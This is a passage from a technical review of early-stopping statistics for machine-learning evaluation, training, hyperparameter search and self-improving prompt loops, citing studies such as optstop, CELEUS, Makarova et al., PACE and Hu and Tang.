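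A Bayesian can reply that the uniform prior assigns zero probability to an accuracy of exactly 65%. If accuracies were drawn from the prior, 95% posterior probabilities would be right about 95% of the time, whatever the stopping rule. Polson and colleagues use e-values to make the distinction for Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data after averaging over their priors. It obeys Ville's inequality if the accuracy under the null hypothesis is also drawn from its prior, but it may not do so for every fixed accuracy the null hypothesis allows.

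So the disagreement is largely about which guarantee is needed. A team with a long record of similar models may have a defensible prior and can reasonably care about being right on average. An outside evaluator who must reassure people with different priors has more reason to want an error limit that holds for every model. The two approaches agree when the null hypothesis is a single value, because the Bayes factor is then an e-process and a threshold of 20 limits the false positive rate to 5%.

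### Sequential evaluation of language models

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a Bayesian evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The tool fits a model of the scores that allows some items to be harder than others, and ends testing when the 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. If reaching that width would take too long, it ends testing once the interval has nearly stopped shrinking.

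Pilditch tried this on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. The evaluations ran to the end while the software recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. The average saving was 73% for yes/no scores and 95% for continuous scores, which carry more information per answer. The shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

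These results show that a shortened run agrees with the full run on the same questions. They are weaker evidence of true performance, because ten attempts at 200 questions still cover only 200 questions. For a model that scores near 50%, the choice of questions alone leaves an uncertainty of about seven points either way. The savings would also be smaller in an evaluation that didn't repeat every question ten times.

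The method assumes that items within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order, but the evaluation framework it plugs into does not shuffle items by default. Pilditch justifies early stopping by the Bayesian principle that the stopping rule is irrelevant to inference. But in one of his simulations of yes/no scores, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to finite samples, so early stopping may not be the cause, but the developer still gets a narrow interval without a reliable error rate.

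A narrow interval also doesn't mean that a model performs adequately. The software would stop just as readily with a precise estimate that the model is bad. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software delays stopping by treating the interval as five times wider than it is, because a model that has always failed might still succeed occasionally. None of the nine main tests was in that range, though a separate simulation covered it.

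*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes for the same kind of goal, an interval of a chosen width. It is designed for a large pool of questions on which the model has already answered but for which correct labels are expensive:

1. A smaller model guesses, for every item, whether the tested model's answer is wrong.
2. The program draws the next item at random, favouring items on which the guess is likely to be off. Every remaining item keeps some chance of selection.
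3. Once the item has a label, the program corrects the overall estimate, giving more weight to items that had a low chance of selection. This keeps each new signal unbiased.
4. It updates a bet against every possible error rate and keeps the values that have survived.
5. It stops when the interval is five points wide or the pool is exhausted.

The researchers compared the full method with a standard e-process and with a version that used neither guesses nor guided selection. The table gives the median number of labels each needed.

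| Question set | Standard e-process | No guesses, uniform selection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saved 54% to 62% of the labels. The simpler version, which makes better use of labels already collected, achieved most of that saving. These savings are relative to another anytime-valid method. If the developer fixes the sample size beforehand, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 1,540 randomly chosen items, whatever the accuracy. A developer who doesn't need to stop early could therefore use fewer labels by planning the sample size.

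*CELEUS* also shows how an evaluation can lose its guarantee without anyone noticing. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the results so far to decide how to group the questions. In an artificial test designed to expose the problem, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with between 2.1% and 3.0% for the e-process methods.

The guarantee requires that the model was fixed before anyone drew the pool, and that the pool is a random sample of the cases people care about. The pool also has to be large, because the method widens the interval to cover performance beyond the pool, and widens it more for smaller pools. With the settings in these experiments, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 items could not give a five-point interval, even with every item labelled. The method reduces only the number of labels needed, because the tested model still has to answer every question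 in the pool.

It isn't clear how much guided selection helps in general. In a preliminary paper, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' records to predict which questions a new model would get right, and chose questions accordingly. On artificial data, no selection rule was best everywhere, and choosing uniformly at random was often competitive. Guided selection works less well when the new model is unlike the earlier ones. Questions with a low chance of selection also need large corrections, which force the betting method to make smaller bets and slow it down. The difference from the results above may come from the data, since they tested no real models. For a small evaluation, random order and a simple betting test look like a reasonable default.

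### The score at the moment of stopping

All these tests limit the chance of a wrong decision, but the score that triggers the decision is still biased upward. In Wald's example, the developer passes the model when Λ reaches 16. The smallest score that can do this depends on how many items have gone by:

| Items at stopping | Lowest score that passes |
|---|---|
| 30 | 90% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 76% |
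| 200 | 73.5% |

A model with a true accuracy of 75% that passes after 30 items will therefore show a score at least 15 points too high. The overstatement is larger when the test stops earlier, because a shorter run needs a higher score to pass.

The same bias appears with the 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70% and scored on 100 items each. Suppose the developer stops at the first checkpoint whose 95% lower confidence bound is above 65%. This requires a score of at least 73%, which each checkpoint has about a 29% chance of reaching, so she will usually stop within the first few. The checkpoint she keeps will have an average score of about 75.4%.

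Her conclusion that true accuracy is above 65% is correct. The score is closer to the truth than the 78.6% expected from peak stopping, but it is still 5.4 points too high. Trying many candidates also weakens the 95% guarantee, which is a separate issue for safety claims. She could report the lower bound, which averages about 68%, or score the chosen checkpoint again on fresh items. *CELEUS* includes a similar warning about its point estimate, which is unbiased at a fixed sample size but may be biased when the data determine when to stop.

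### Clinical trials stopped early for benefit

We can check how large this bias is in practice in medicine, where several trials often study the same question and only some stop early. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit and estimation of treatment effects* (Bassler, Briel, Montori et al., 2010) compared trials that stopped early for benefit with matching trials that did not, across 63 medical questions. The comparison used the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it.

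The relative risks in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the matching completed trials (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). For example, if the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would have shown about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together did not show a significant benefit, although this doesn't prove that the treatments were useless.

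Large differences occurred in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, which matches the pattern in the table of passing scores. The difference was no smaller in trials with a formal statistical stopping rule, which controls false positives but doesn't correct the estimate. An earlier review, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, had also found larger effects in trials with fewer events, and advised clinicians to view them with scepticism.

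In a letter to the journal, Berry, Carlin and Connor objected to the comparison and denied any "substantive bias" in the estimation of treatment effects. They disclosed that Berry was president and part owner of a company that designs adaptive trials, and that Connor worked there. On a later podcast, Berry and Viele argued that bias should be averaged over every way a trial could turn out, including those in which it continues, and that it is a mistake to look only at trials that stopped.

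Suppose a developer tests a model whose true accuracy is 70% on 100 items and stops if it gets at least 73 right. Otherwise, she tests it on another 100 and reports the result for all 200.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 100 items | 29% | 75.4% |
| Continues to 200 items | 71% | 68.9% |
| All runs, counted equally | 100% | 70.8% |
| All runs, weighted by number of items | 100% | 70.0% |

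Averaged over all runs, the bias is under one point, and weighting runs by their amount of data removes it. Early stopping therefore causes little bias in a review that pools every trial of a treatment and gives larger trials more weight. The critics are also right that comparing stopped trials with continued ones exaggerates the problem. Trials that continue tend to have had disappointing early results, so their estimates are slightly too low. In this example, the stopped runs overstate the truth by 5.4 points but exceed the continued runs by 6.5.

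But that average doesn't help someone who has only the stopped trial. *Problems of stopping trials early* (Guyatt, Briel and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1989 simulation in which trials stopped early for benefit overestimated the effect on average. Doctors may act on such a trial before any others have reported. A developer who stops at a threshold and releases the model is in the same position, because the runs that would have balanced the estimate never happened.

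The reporting rules for trials at least help readers judge the risk. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that unplanned looks at the data after very few events are likely to come "at a random extreme", and asks researchers to state why a trial ended early and who made the decision. The equivalent for a model evaluation would be publishing the stopping rule and the number of items used alongside the score.

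## Stopping training and hyperparameter search when gains fall within measurement error

Sequential tests check whether one fixed candidate meets a required level of performance. During training or hyperparameter search, the developer more often wants to know whether to continue. One approach is to stop when any remaining improvement would be too small to detect on the selection set.

### Patience rules and the moving peak

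Most developers end training with a *patience rule*. They measure the validation error at regular intervals and save the weights whenever it reaches a new low. After a set number of checks without a new low (the patience), they stop and restore the saved weights.

Noise alone can delay stopping under such a rule. If all checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, checkpoint t has the best score so far with probability 1/t. Twenty checkpoints will produce about 2.6 apparent improvements on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20), and each one restarts the wait. The restored weights can also be a poor choice for reasons other than noise. In the 2026 fine-tuning runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was less accurate than the last one.

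The validation curve with 16 local minima, described earlier, shows how poorly defined the peak can be. The validation set had about 53 examples, a quarter of the problem's 214. The curve's lowest point was only 1.1% below an early dip, and could easily have fallen elsewhere with a different validation set of the same size. Prechelt notes that such minima tend to be close in height but may be far apart in time, so a small measurement error can change the stopping point greatly.

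His criteria come in three families. Write E(t) for the validation error after epoch t and E_opt(t) for the lowest validation error up to then. The *generalization loss* is the percentage by which the current error exceeds that minimum:

GL(t) = 100 × (E(t) / E_opt(t) − 1).

The criterion GL₂ stops training when this exceeds 2, and GL₅ when it exceeds 5.

The second family allows for training that is still making fast progress, since a network that is learning quickly may recover from a temporary rise. Prechelt divides training into strips of five epochs and measures progress by comparing the average training error in a strip with the lowest:

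P(t) = 1000 × (average training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1).

The PQ criterion stops training when GL(t)/P(t) exceeds a chosen value. If validation error is 2% above its minimum and P is 5, the quotient is 0.4, so training continues under PQ₀.₅. If P then drops to 3 while validation error stays the same, the quotient rises to 0.67 and training stops.

The third family, UP, ignores the size of changes in validation error. UP₄ stops when the error has risen over four successive strips. Patience instead counts every check without a new low, whether or not the error is rising.

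The table gives some of Prechelt's averages, with training time and test error relative to GL₂. The last column is the share of runs in which a criterion reached the lowest validation error of any of the 14 criteria.

| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
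| GL₅ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

As reported earlier, going from UP₂ to PQ₃ lowers test error by about 4% but takes four times as much training. Moving to GL₂ achieves two thirds of that gain with only 30% more training time. Getting the remaining 1.2% triples the training time. That last gain is probably real, since it is an average over 1,296 runs measured on separate test data, but a developer with one run and a small validation set could not have detected it. A gain within measurement error can still be worth having if training takes little time.

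None of these criteria accounts for the size of the measurement error. If the best checkpoint so far made 30 mistakes on 100 items, GL₅ stops as soon as a later one makes 32, even though the standard error is 4.6 mistakes.

### How much a search could still gain

Each trial in a hyperparameter search requires training a model, so developers often use *Bayesian optimization* to choose which setting to try next. It fits a *surrogate model*, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far, assuming that similar settings give similar errors. For any setting γ, tried or not, the surrogate gives a predicted error μ(γ) with standard deviation σ(γ). An *acquisition function* uses these two values to choose a setting with low predicted error or high uncertainty.

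The *simple regret* is the error of the best setting tried so far minus the lowest error that any setting could achieve. If developers knew this difference, they could stop searching once it was small enough. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2021) places an upper bound on it and compares that bound with the measurement error.

They begin by asking what a smaller regret would be worth. The search can only minimize the validation error, which may differ from the true error by up to some amount ε for any setting. Write r for the simple regret measured on validation data. The chosen setting's true error can be ε higher than its validation error, which is itself r above the lowest possible. The truly best setting can be up to ε better than its validation error suggests. Hence

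true error of the chosen setting − true error of the best setting ≤ 2ε + r.

Once r is well below ε, reducing it further hardly changes the total. The procedure then has three steps.

1. **Bound the regret.** For some multiplier w, the true value at each setting should lie between μ(γ) − wσ(γ) and μ(γ) + wσ(γ) with high probability. The bound is

 R = (lowest μ + wσ among the settings tried) − (lowest μ − wσ among all settings).

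The first term is a cautious estimate of the best result so far, and the second is an optimistic estimate of the best result possible.

2. **Estimate the measurement error.** In k-fold *cross-validation*, the developer divides the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part left out, and averages the k errors on the parts left out. If those errors have variance v, the standard error of their average is roughly

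 s = √( (1/k + n_val/n_train) × v ),

 where n_val and n_train are the numbers of examples used for validation and training in each fold. The 1/k term would be enough if the folds were independent. The other term corrects for the overlap between their training sets.

3. **Stop when R < s**, using the value of s for the best setting so far.

With ten folds, the factor multiplying v is 1/10 + 1/9, or about 0.21. If the fold errors for the best setting have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, v is 4 and s = √(0.21 × 4), or about 0.92 points. If the cautious estimate of the best result so far is 12.3% and the optimistic estimate over all settings is 10.9%, R is 1.4 points, which is above s, so the search continues. If further trials raise the optimistic estimate to 11.6%, R falls to 0.7 points, which is below s, and the search stops.

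This threshold may be too generous. It uses s, the uncertainty in one setting's score, but the developer is comparing two settings scored on the same folds, so their errors partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 × 0.92, or 0.65 points. The search in the example would then stop while a gain of 0.7 points, slightly more than one standard error of the difference, was still possible.

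### Overfitting during the search

In the companion study *Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Makarova, Shen and colleagues tuned a linear model, a random forest and XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) on 19 small datasets. They ran each 200-trial search with ten random seeds, using ten-fold cross-validation. On one dataset, the linear model's test error rose on average as its validation error fell, despite the cross-validation. The two tree-based methods overfitted less on the same data. The researchers suspect that overfitting occurs where validation and test errors are only weakly correlated across settings, a correlation that a developer can't check without the test set.

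In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often a search selects a setting with higher test error than an earlier setting that had led on validation. They took the test error of the final setting and subtracted the lowest test error among all the settings that had led on validation at some point. They then divided the difference by the largest test improvement that any of those leaders had made over the first setting. A value of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of its largest test improvement, and a value above 1 means the final setting had higher test error than the first.

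About 60% of runs lost nothing, 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain, and 10% ended up worse than the first setting. These figures leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved the test result by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results varied widely between collections of experiments: one had almost no losses, while in two others over half the runs lost something. The true rates of loss may be somewhat lower, because the comparison uses whichever earlier leader has the best test score, and some of those scores are good by luck. Most of the searches were random, so the figures don't measure Bayesian optimization specifically.

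### What the noise-based rule saved

Makarova and colleagues compared their rule with patience rules and with thresholds on two acquisition functions. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which the surrogate predicts a new trial will beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. *Probability of improvement* is the predicted chance that a new trial will beat the best so far by any amount. Each cell shows the average training time saved, followed by the change in test error compared with running all 200 trials. A positive change means stopping early made the result worse.

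| Stopping rule | Linear model | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new best in 10 trials | 94%, −0.3% | 94%, +3.0% | 94%, +5.3% |
| No new best in 50 trials | 71%, −0.4% | 72%, +2.3% | 72%, +2.9% |
| Expected improvement below 10⁻¹⁷ | 97%, −0.6% | 99%, +5.2% | 80%, +4.5% |
| Probability of improvement below 10⁻¹³ | 97%, −0.6% | 99%, +5.5% | 83%, +4.4% |
| Regret bound below measurement error | 37%, −0.3% | 21%, +0.1% | 25%, +0.4% |

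For the two tree-based methods, the noise-based rule kept nearly all the benefit of tuning and saved between a fifth and a quarter of the time. The other rules saved much more time, but their test error was 2% to 6% higher. For the linear model, stopping almost immediately did no measurable harm, and the noise-based rule ran far longer for no benefit. Its improvement of 0.3% is also too small to show that it prevents overfitting, since results varied by several percent between experiments.

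The average savings include both searches that stopped early and searches that never did. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Makarova and colleagues report that the rule did not stop the search in more than half of the experiments. One reason is that the surrogate is less reliable with many hyperparameters, which keeps R large. Tuning three of XGBoost's hyperparameters instead of nine raised the average saving from 15% to 22% in the workshop version but made no difference in the longer study.

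Thresholds for expected improvement and probability of improvement are hard to choose in advance. Expected improvement is in the units of the error, so a threshold that suits one problem may be useless for another. Probability of improvement ignores how large the improvement would be. Even the tiny thresholds in the table, which follow earlier recommendations, ended the search too soon for the tree-based methods. A badly fitted surrogate could also push these quantities down to between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻²⁰⁰.

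The regret bound is in the same units as the error, so developers who don't use cross-validation can set a tolerance they understand, but the search can still stop too early. When Makarova and colleagues tuned neural networks with a tolerance of 0.01, all 200 searches stopped early, and in 41 of them the true regret exceeded the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 112 searches stopped early, and 12 exceeded it. On one dataset, the larger tolerance cut the running time by 94%, but completing the search would have roughly halved the test error. A regret of 0.01 was large compared with the errors on that dataset.

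The high-probability guarantee behind the bound is also weaker in practice than in theory. The researchers reduced the square of w to a fifth of its theoretical value to make the rule stop sooner. In the neural-network experiments, they also fitted the surrogate only to the better half of the trials. In a test on one dataset, the bound fell below the true regret 537 times when they fitted the surrogate this way, compared with 9 times when they used every trial.

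### Newer stopping rules

*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) gives a rule meant to stop only when the regret, the gap between the error at the chosen setting and the best achievable error, is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It applies to searches that always try the setting with the most optimistic estimate. The best achievable error should be no lower than that estimate, and the error at the chosen setting should be no higher than its cautious estimate. The regret there is therefore at most 2wσ, where σ is the model's standard deviation at that setting and w is the number of standard deviations between the central estimate and either bound, plus a small correction for settings that vary continuously. The paper tightens this older bound by about 30%, mainly by using a narrower interval at the setting just tried.

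The new bound is still very cautious when its assumptions hold. On artificial problems with six hyperparameters and a correctly specified surrogate, it used 483 to 510 of 512 trials. A version of the earlier regret bound with a fixed tolerance used 40 to 65 and met the target every time. When the search had to estimate the surrogate's parameters from the data, as it would in practice, both fell short of the 95% target: the earlier rule succeeded in 18% of runs and the new one in 60% to 72%.

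Wang and colleagues also tuned a random forest to recognize handwritten digits and a support vector machine (another kind of classifier) to recognize clothing. A run counted as successful if its final validation error was at most 3% for digits or 16.5% for clothing.

| Task | Rule | Average trials | Success rate | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Full budget | 128 | 94% | 1.7% |
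| Digits | Earlier regret bound | 16 | 56% | 3.0% |
| Digits | New bound | 57 | 78% | 2.3% |
| Clothing | Full budget | 64 | 88% | 15.5% |
| Clothing | Earlier regret bound | 11 | 60% | 16.2% |
| Clothing | New bound | 33 | 76% | 15.8% |

The new rule looks clearly better than the earlier one, but going from 11 trials to 64 may have brought little real improvement. The clothing validation set had 2,000 images, so an error rate of 16% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the difference in error rate between 11 trials and 64. Scoring the settings on the same images makes the comparison more precise than this standard error suggests. The success rate counts progress on the validation score, whether or not it carries over to new images.

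A stopping rule can also account for the cost of each trial. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) judges a search by its regret plus the total cost of its trials. Its stopping rule builds on acquisition functions that weigh the expected improvement against the cost of obtaining it. Pairing the rule with those functions usually matched or beat other combinations of stopping rule and acquisition function on this measure. Accounting for cost makes a threshold on expected improvement easier to interpret, provided the developer can say how much a lower error is worth.

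A developer can also save time within each trial by stopping cross-validation early for settings that look bad after the first few folds. *Don't Waste Your Time* (Bergman, Purucker and Hutter, 2024) tested two rules for doing this. The aggressive rule dropped a setting if its average so far was no better than the leader's average. The forgiving rule dropped it only if that average was no better than the leader's worst fold, which allows for ordinary variation between folds. On 36 datasets with an hour per search, the forgiving rule matched the best validation score of full cross-validation on all but about two datasets on average, in roughly half the time. The aggressive rule failed on almost half the datasets. About 40% of the time, it would have dropped the best neural network setting found by full cross-validation after seeing only one of that setting's folds.

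In the ten-fold comparison that Bergman and colleagues show, the forgiving rule's gains in validation score carried over to test data for random forests but not for the neural network.

### A precise score can still be wrong

The noise-based rule accounts for variation between folds but not for errors that all folds share. Makarova and colleagues treat the bias of cross-validation as negligible, which is reasonable when the labels are correct and new cases resemble the old ones. This assumption is unreasonable for a flawed score, such as the script that accepts any answer containing the right number, because every fold would share the flaw and the scores would agree closely despite it.

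In that situation, the rule can make things worse by prolonging optimization of the flawed score. Close agreement between folds or additional data makes s smaller, so the bound R must fall further before the search stops. If the score comes from a learned reward model, precise measurement could prolong the search well into overoptimization.

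## Acceptance tests in systems that improve themselves

In a self-improving system, each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, whereas a hyperparameter search tries many settings without changing the program that does the searching. The system or a second model proposes a change to a prompt, a tool or some code, and a program scores the new version on a small set of tasks. If it scores higher than the *incumbent*, the version in use, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the system discards it. This rule, *greedy acceptance*, applies peak stopping at each step. If scores are repeatable, the final version has the highest score of any version tested.

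A stricter system accepts a change only when there is strong evidence that it helps. This threshold applies to each change separately, so the run as a whole still needs a budget to end it.

### The PACE test

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies the betting test described earlier to this decision:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same item.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the item.
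3. Otherwise, bet half the current wealth, which starts at 1, that the candidate is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half. The wealth is then an e-process, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

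That limit applies to a single decision about a candidate that doesn't depend on the items. If the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of twenty useless proposals could be as high as 64%. The loop also reuses its items, so later candidates can adapt to them. Shawn claims the guarantee only for single decisions and treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question.

### How strong a candidate must be

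The figures in this subsection are calculated from the four steps above, not taken from experiments. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins. Offsetting each loss takes almost two more wins. A candidate with two losses needs 11 wins, and one with five needs 16.

If the candidate wins a share p of the disagreements in the long run, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

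p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5

per disagreement. This is positive only if p exceeds ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%. Dividing ln 20 by the average change gives the approximate number of disagreements before acceptance:

| Share of disagreements won | Disagreements needed on average |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 70% | 39 |
| 65% | 143 |
| 63% or less | No reliable acceptance |

A candidate that wins 60% of disagreements is a real improvement, but if the test bets half its wealth on each one, the wealth shrinks in the long run and the candidate can pass only through a lucky streak. Betting a fifth would let it pass after about 150 disagreements on average.

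Suppose two versions disagree on 20% of items. If the candidate is right on 70% of those, it is 8 percentage points more accurate overall, and the test needs about 200 items to accept it. A set of 40 items would contain about eight disagreements, and the candidate would have to be right on all of them, which would happen about 6% of the time. A candidate only as accurate as the current version would pass 0.4% of the time, but this rate is low mainly because the test accepts very few candidates of any kind at this sample size.

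### Experiments with a planted improvement

Shawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which answered school mathematics questions. A separate model proposed edits to their prompts, and the loop scored each edit on the same 40 items. An accepted edit counted as a false commit if it did not raise accuracy on another 120 items, which the loop never used.

In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it gave a large, known gain. Each row of the table averages five runs, and gains are in percentage points.

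| Model | Rule | Accepted edits per run | False commits | Edits that lowered accuracy | Final gain (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 (3) |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 (4) |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 (30) |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 (4) |

PACE accepted the planted improvement each time and nothing else. This brought no extra accuracy with the smaller model. With the larger model, results were much more consistent, but five runs are too few to be sure of the difference in average gain. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance because it could stop each comparison early. A paired test with a fixed number of items made the same decisions as PACE, so requiring evidence mattered more here than the betting method.

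An improvement of 57 points is easy to detect because it puts a candidate about 23 items ahead on a set of 40. Shawn also tried a milder harmful instruction, and removing it was worth about 18 points, or a lead of about seven items. In that test, PACE gained 14 points on average with no false commits. Greedy acceptance made 17% false commits but ended up more accurate, with a gain of 18 points.

A further experiment had no planted improvement, and the models sampled their answers randomly, so scores varied between evaluations. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false commits. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points for the 0.5B model and 3.1 points for the 1.5B model, though the 1.5B model's result varied by 7 points between runs. The 3B model's accuracy did not fall.

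PACE accepted one change in three runs with the 0.5B model, one in three runs with the 1.5B model, and none with the 3B model. Its reported false-commit rate of 33% for the two smaller models implies that both accepted changes were false, so the result of no false commits holds only for the controlled experiment. In these runs, a rule that rejected every change would have done equally well.

### Experiments with ordinary proposals

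*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Litao Hu and Yutong Tang, October 2026) tested whether stricter acceptance tests improve whole runs when nobody has planted a large gain. It starts with a model of when stricter tests should help.

Suppose the true effects of proposed changes average μ, with standard deviation s, and the measurement error of a gain has standard deviation e. By the shrinkage formula given earlier for checkpoints, the expected true gain is positive when the measured gain exceeds −μ × e²/s². The bar should therefore be high when most changes do harm, when they differ little from each other, or when the measurements are noisy. (The formula assumes independent errors. The full model also allows for the error that all candidates share because they face the same incumbent.)

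In a pilot with a 1.5B model sorting questions by type, later prompt changes altered the score by an average of −9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1. Assuming an illustrative error variance of 0.15 per item, the best threshold for accepting such a change would be a measured gain of about 17 points with 16 test items and 1 point with 256. The first rewrite of the one-sentence starting prompt had an average effect of +5.6 points, with a spread of 8.6. Its best threshold with 16 items is therefore about −7 points, so it is worth accepting even if it scores slightly worse than the original.

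Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before starting the main runs. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run had 20 rounds of up to four rewrites and used the same selection items throughout. They measured true accuracy on 600 other items. The proposer received failures from a separate pool, so changing the size of the selection set changed only the evaluation. They ran each rule at each set size eight times for each of four combinations of model and task.

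Besides greedy acceptance, they tested three stricter rules. *McNemar's test* is a standard paired test that counts only the items on which the candidate and the incumbent differ, and they applied it at the 5% level. *Select-then-confirm* chooses the best candidate on half the selection items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The *Bayes gate* estimates each candidate's true gain from the model and the pilot data, and accepts the best one if its estimated and measured gains are both positive. The table gives the final gains in true accuracy, in percentage points, with 16 selection items.

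| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 for greedy acceptance. To accept a change, it needs at least five wins and no losses, which is a lead of 31 points on 16 items. It therefore missed almost all the available gain with the 7B model on TREC. Averaged over the four settings, select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance and the Bayes gate 2.1 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant, and the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 3 points or more.

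On TREC, a larger selection set helped more than any rule. With 256 items instead of 16, greedy acceptance gained 24.2 points with the 1.5B model and 20.4 with the 7B model, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. On GSM8K, the extra items made no clear difference.

At the end of a greedy run, the selection scores also overstated true accuracy, by 13 to 20 points with sets of 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with sets of 256.

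Hu and Tang tested PACE only on single decisions, each with newly drawn items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while PACE raised it by 0.02. With 128 items, greedy acceptance raised accuracy by 0.50 points and PACE by 0.43. In small exploratory experiments on whole runs, they used a different betting test, which adjusts its bets. With 16 items, it accepted nothing in 12 runs. With 64 items, it gained 2 to 10 points less than greedy acceptance on TREC. On Banking77 with the 1.5B model, it accepted nothing and so avoided greedy acceptance's losses of nearly 4 points.

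### The incumbent's hidden threshold

Greedy acceptance on a reused set can be stricter than it looks. A measured gain is

true gain + candidate's error − incumbent's error.

The incumbent was often accepted partly because of a lucky score. When the loop reuses the same items, the luck stays in that score, and the next candidate has to beat it. In late rounds with 16 items, the incumbent's score was about 13.6 points too high, after correcting for the starting prompt's own error. A candidate with no luck of its own would have to be better by more than that to score higher, so greedy acceptance would have a threshold that nobody set. Rewrites of the incumbent probably share some of its luck, which would lower the threshold.

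Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". In the first round with 16 items, the measured gain from accepted changes exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 their model predicts. When the incumbent had already won on the same items, the excess was only 5.2 points, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for fresh items. A hidden threshold would produce this lower figure, but the result doesn't prove that one caused it.

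They also tried drawing new items every round, which removes the incumbent's lasting advantage. Over three TREC runs, greedy acceptance made 33 changes instead of 16, and 39% of them were harmful, compared with 25% on the reused set. The final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This suggests reuse can protect a system from bad changes, although the runs with fresh items also had fewer valid proposals.

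The threshold might also block real improvements. About 14% of late candidates scored up to 1.8 points above the incumbent on the held-out items, and almost none were accepted. These gains are within measurement error, so it isn't clear how many were real.

### Why the two studies disagree

Shawn mainly counts bad acceptances, while Hu and Tang ask how good the final system is. A run can accept several useless changes and still finish well if it also accepts the few that matter. In the controlled PACE experiment, the change that mattered was large enough to pass any sensible test. Ordinary first rewrites on TREC raised the score by only a few points on average, and a strict test on 16 items usually missed them.

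On a reused set, a strict test also adds to the hidden threshold. To pass PACE, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses against an incumbent whose score may already be lucky. With 16 items, this is a lead of at least 50 percentage points.

Random sampling may explain why greedy acceptance made so many more changes in Shawn's second experiment. If the program rescored the incumbent in each round, a lucky score would not carry over, so there would be little hidden threshold. Hu and Tang stored each version's score, so lucky scores did carry over, and their greedy runs with 16 items made only about two changes each. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The loss of accuracy that Shawn found also appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs on Banking77, but not in the pre-registered ones.

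### Limiting errors over a whole run

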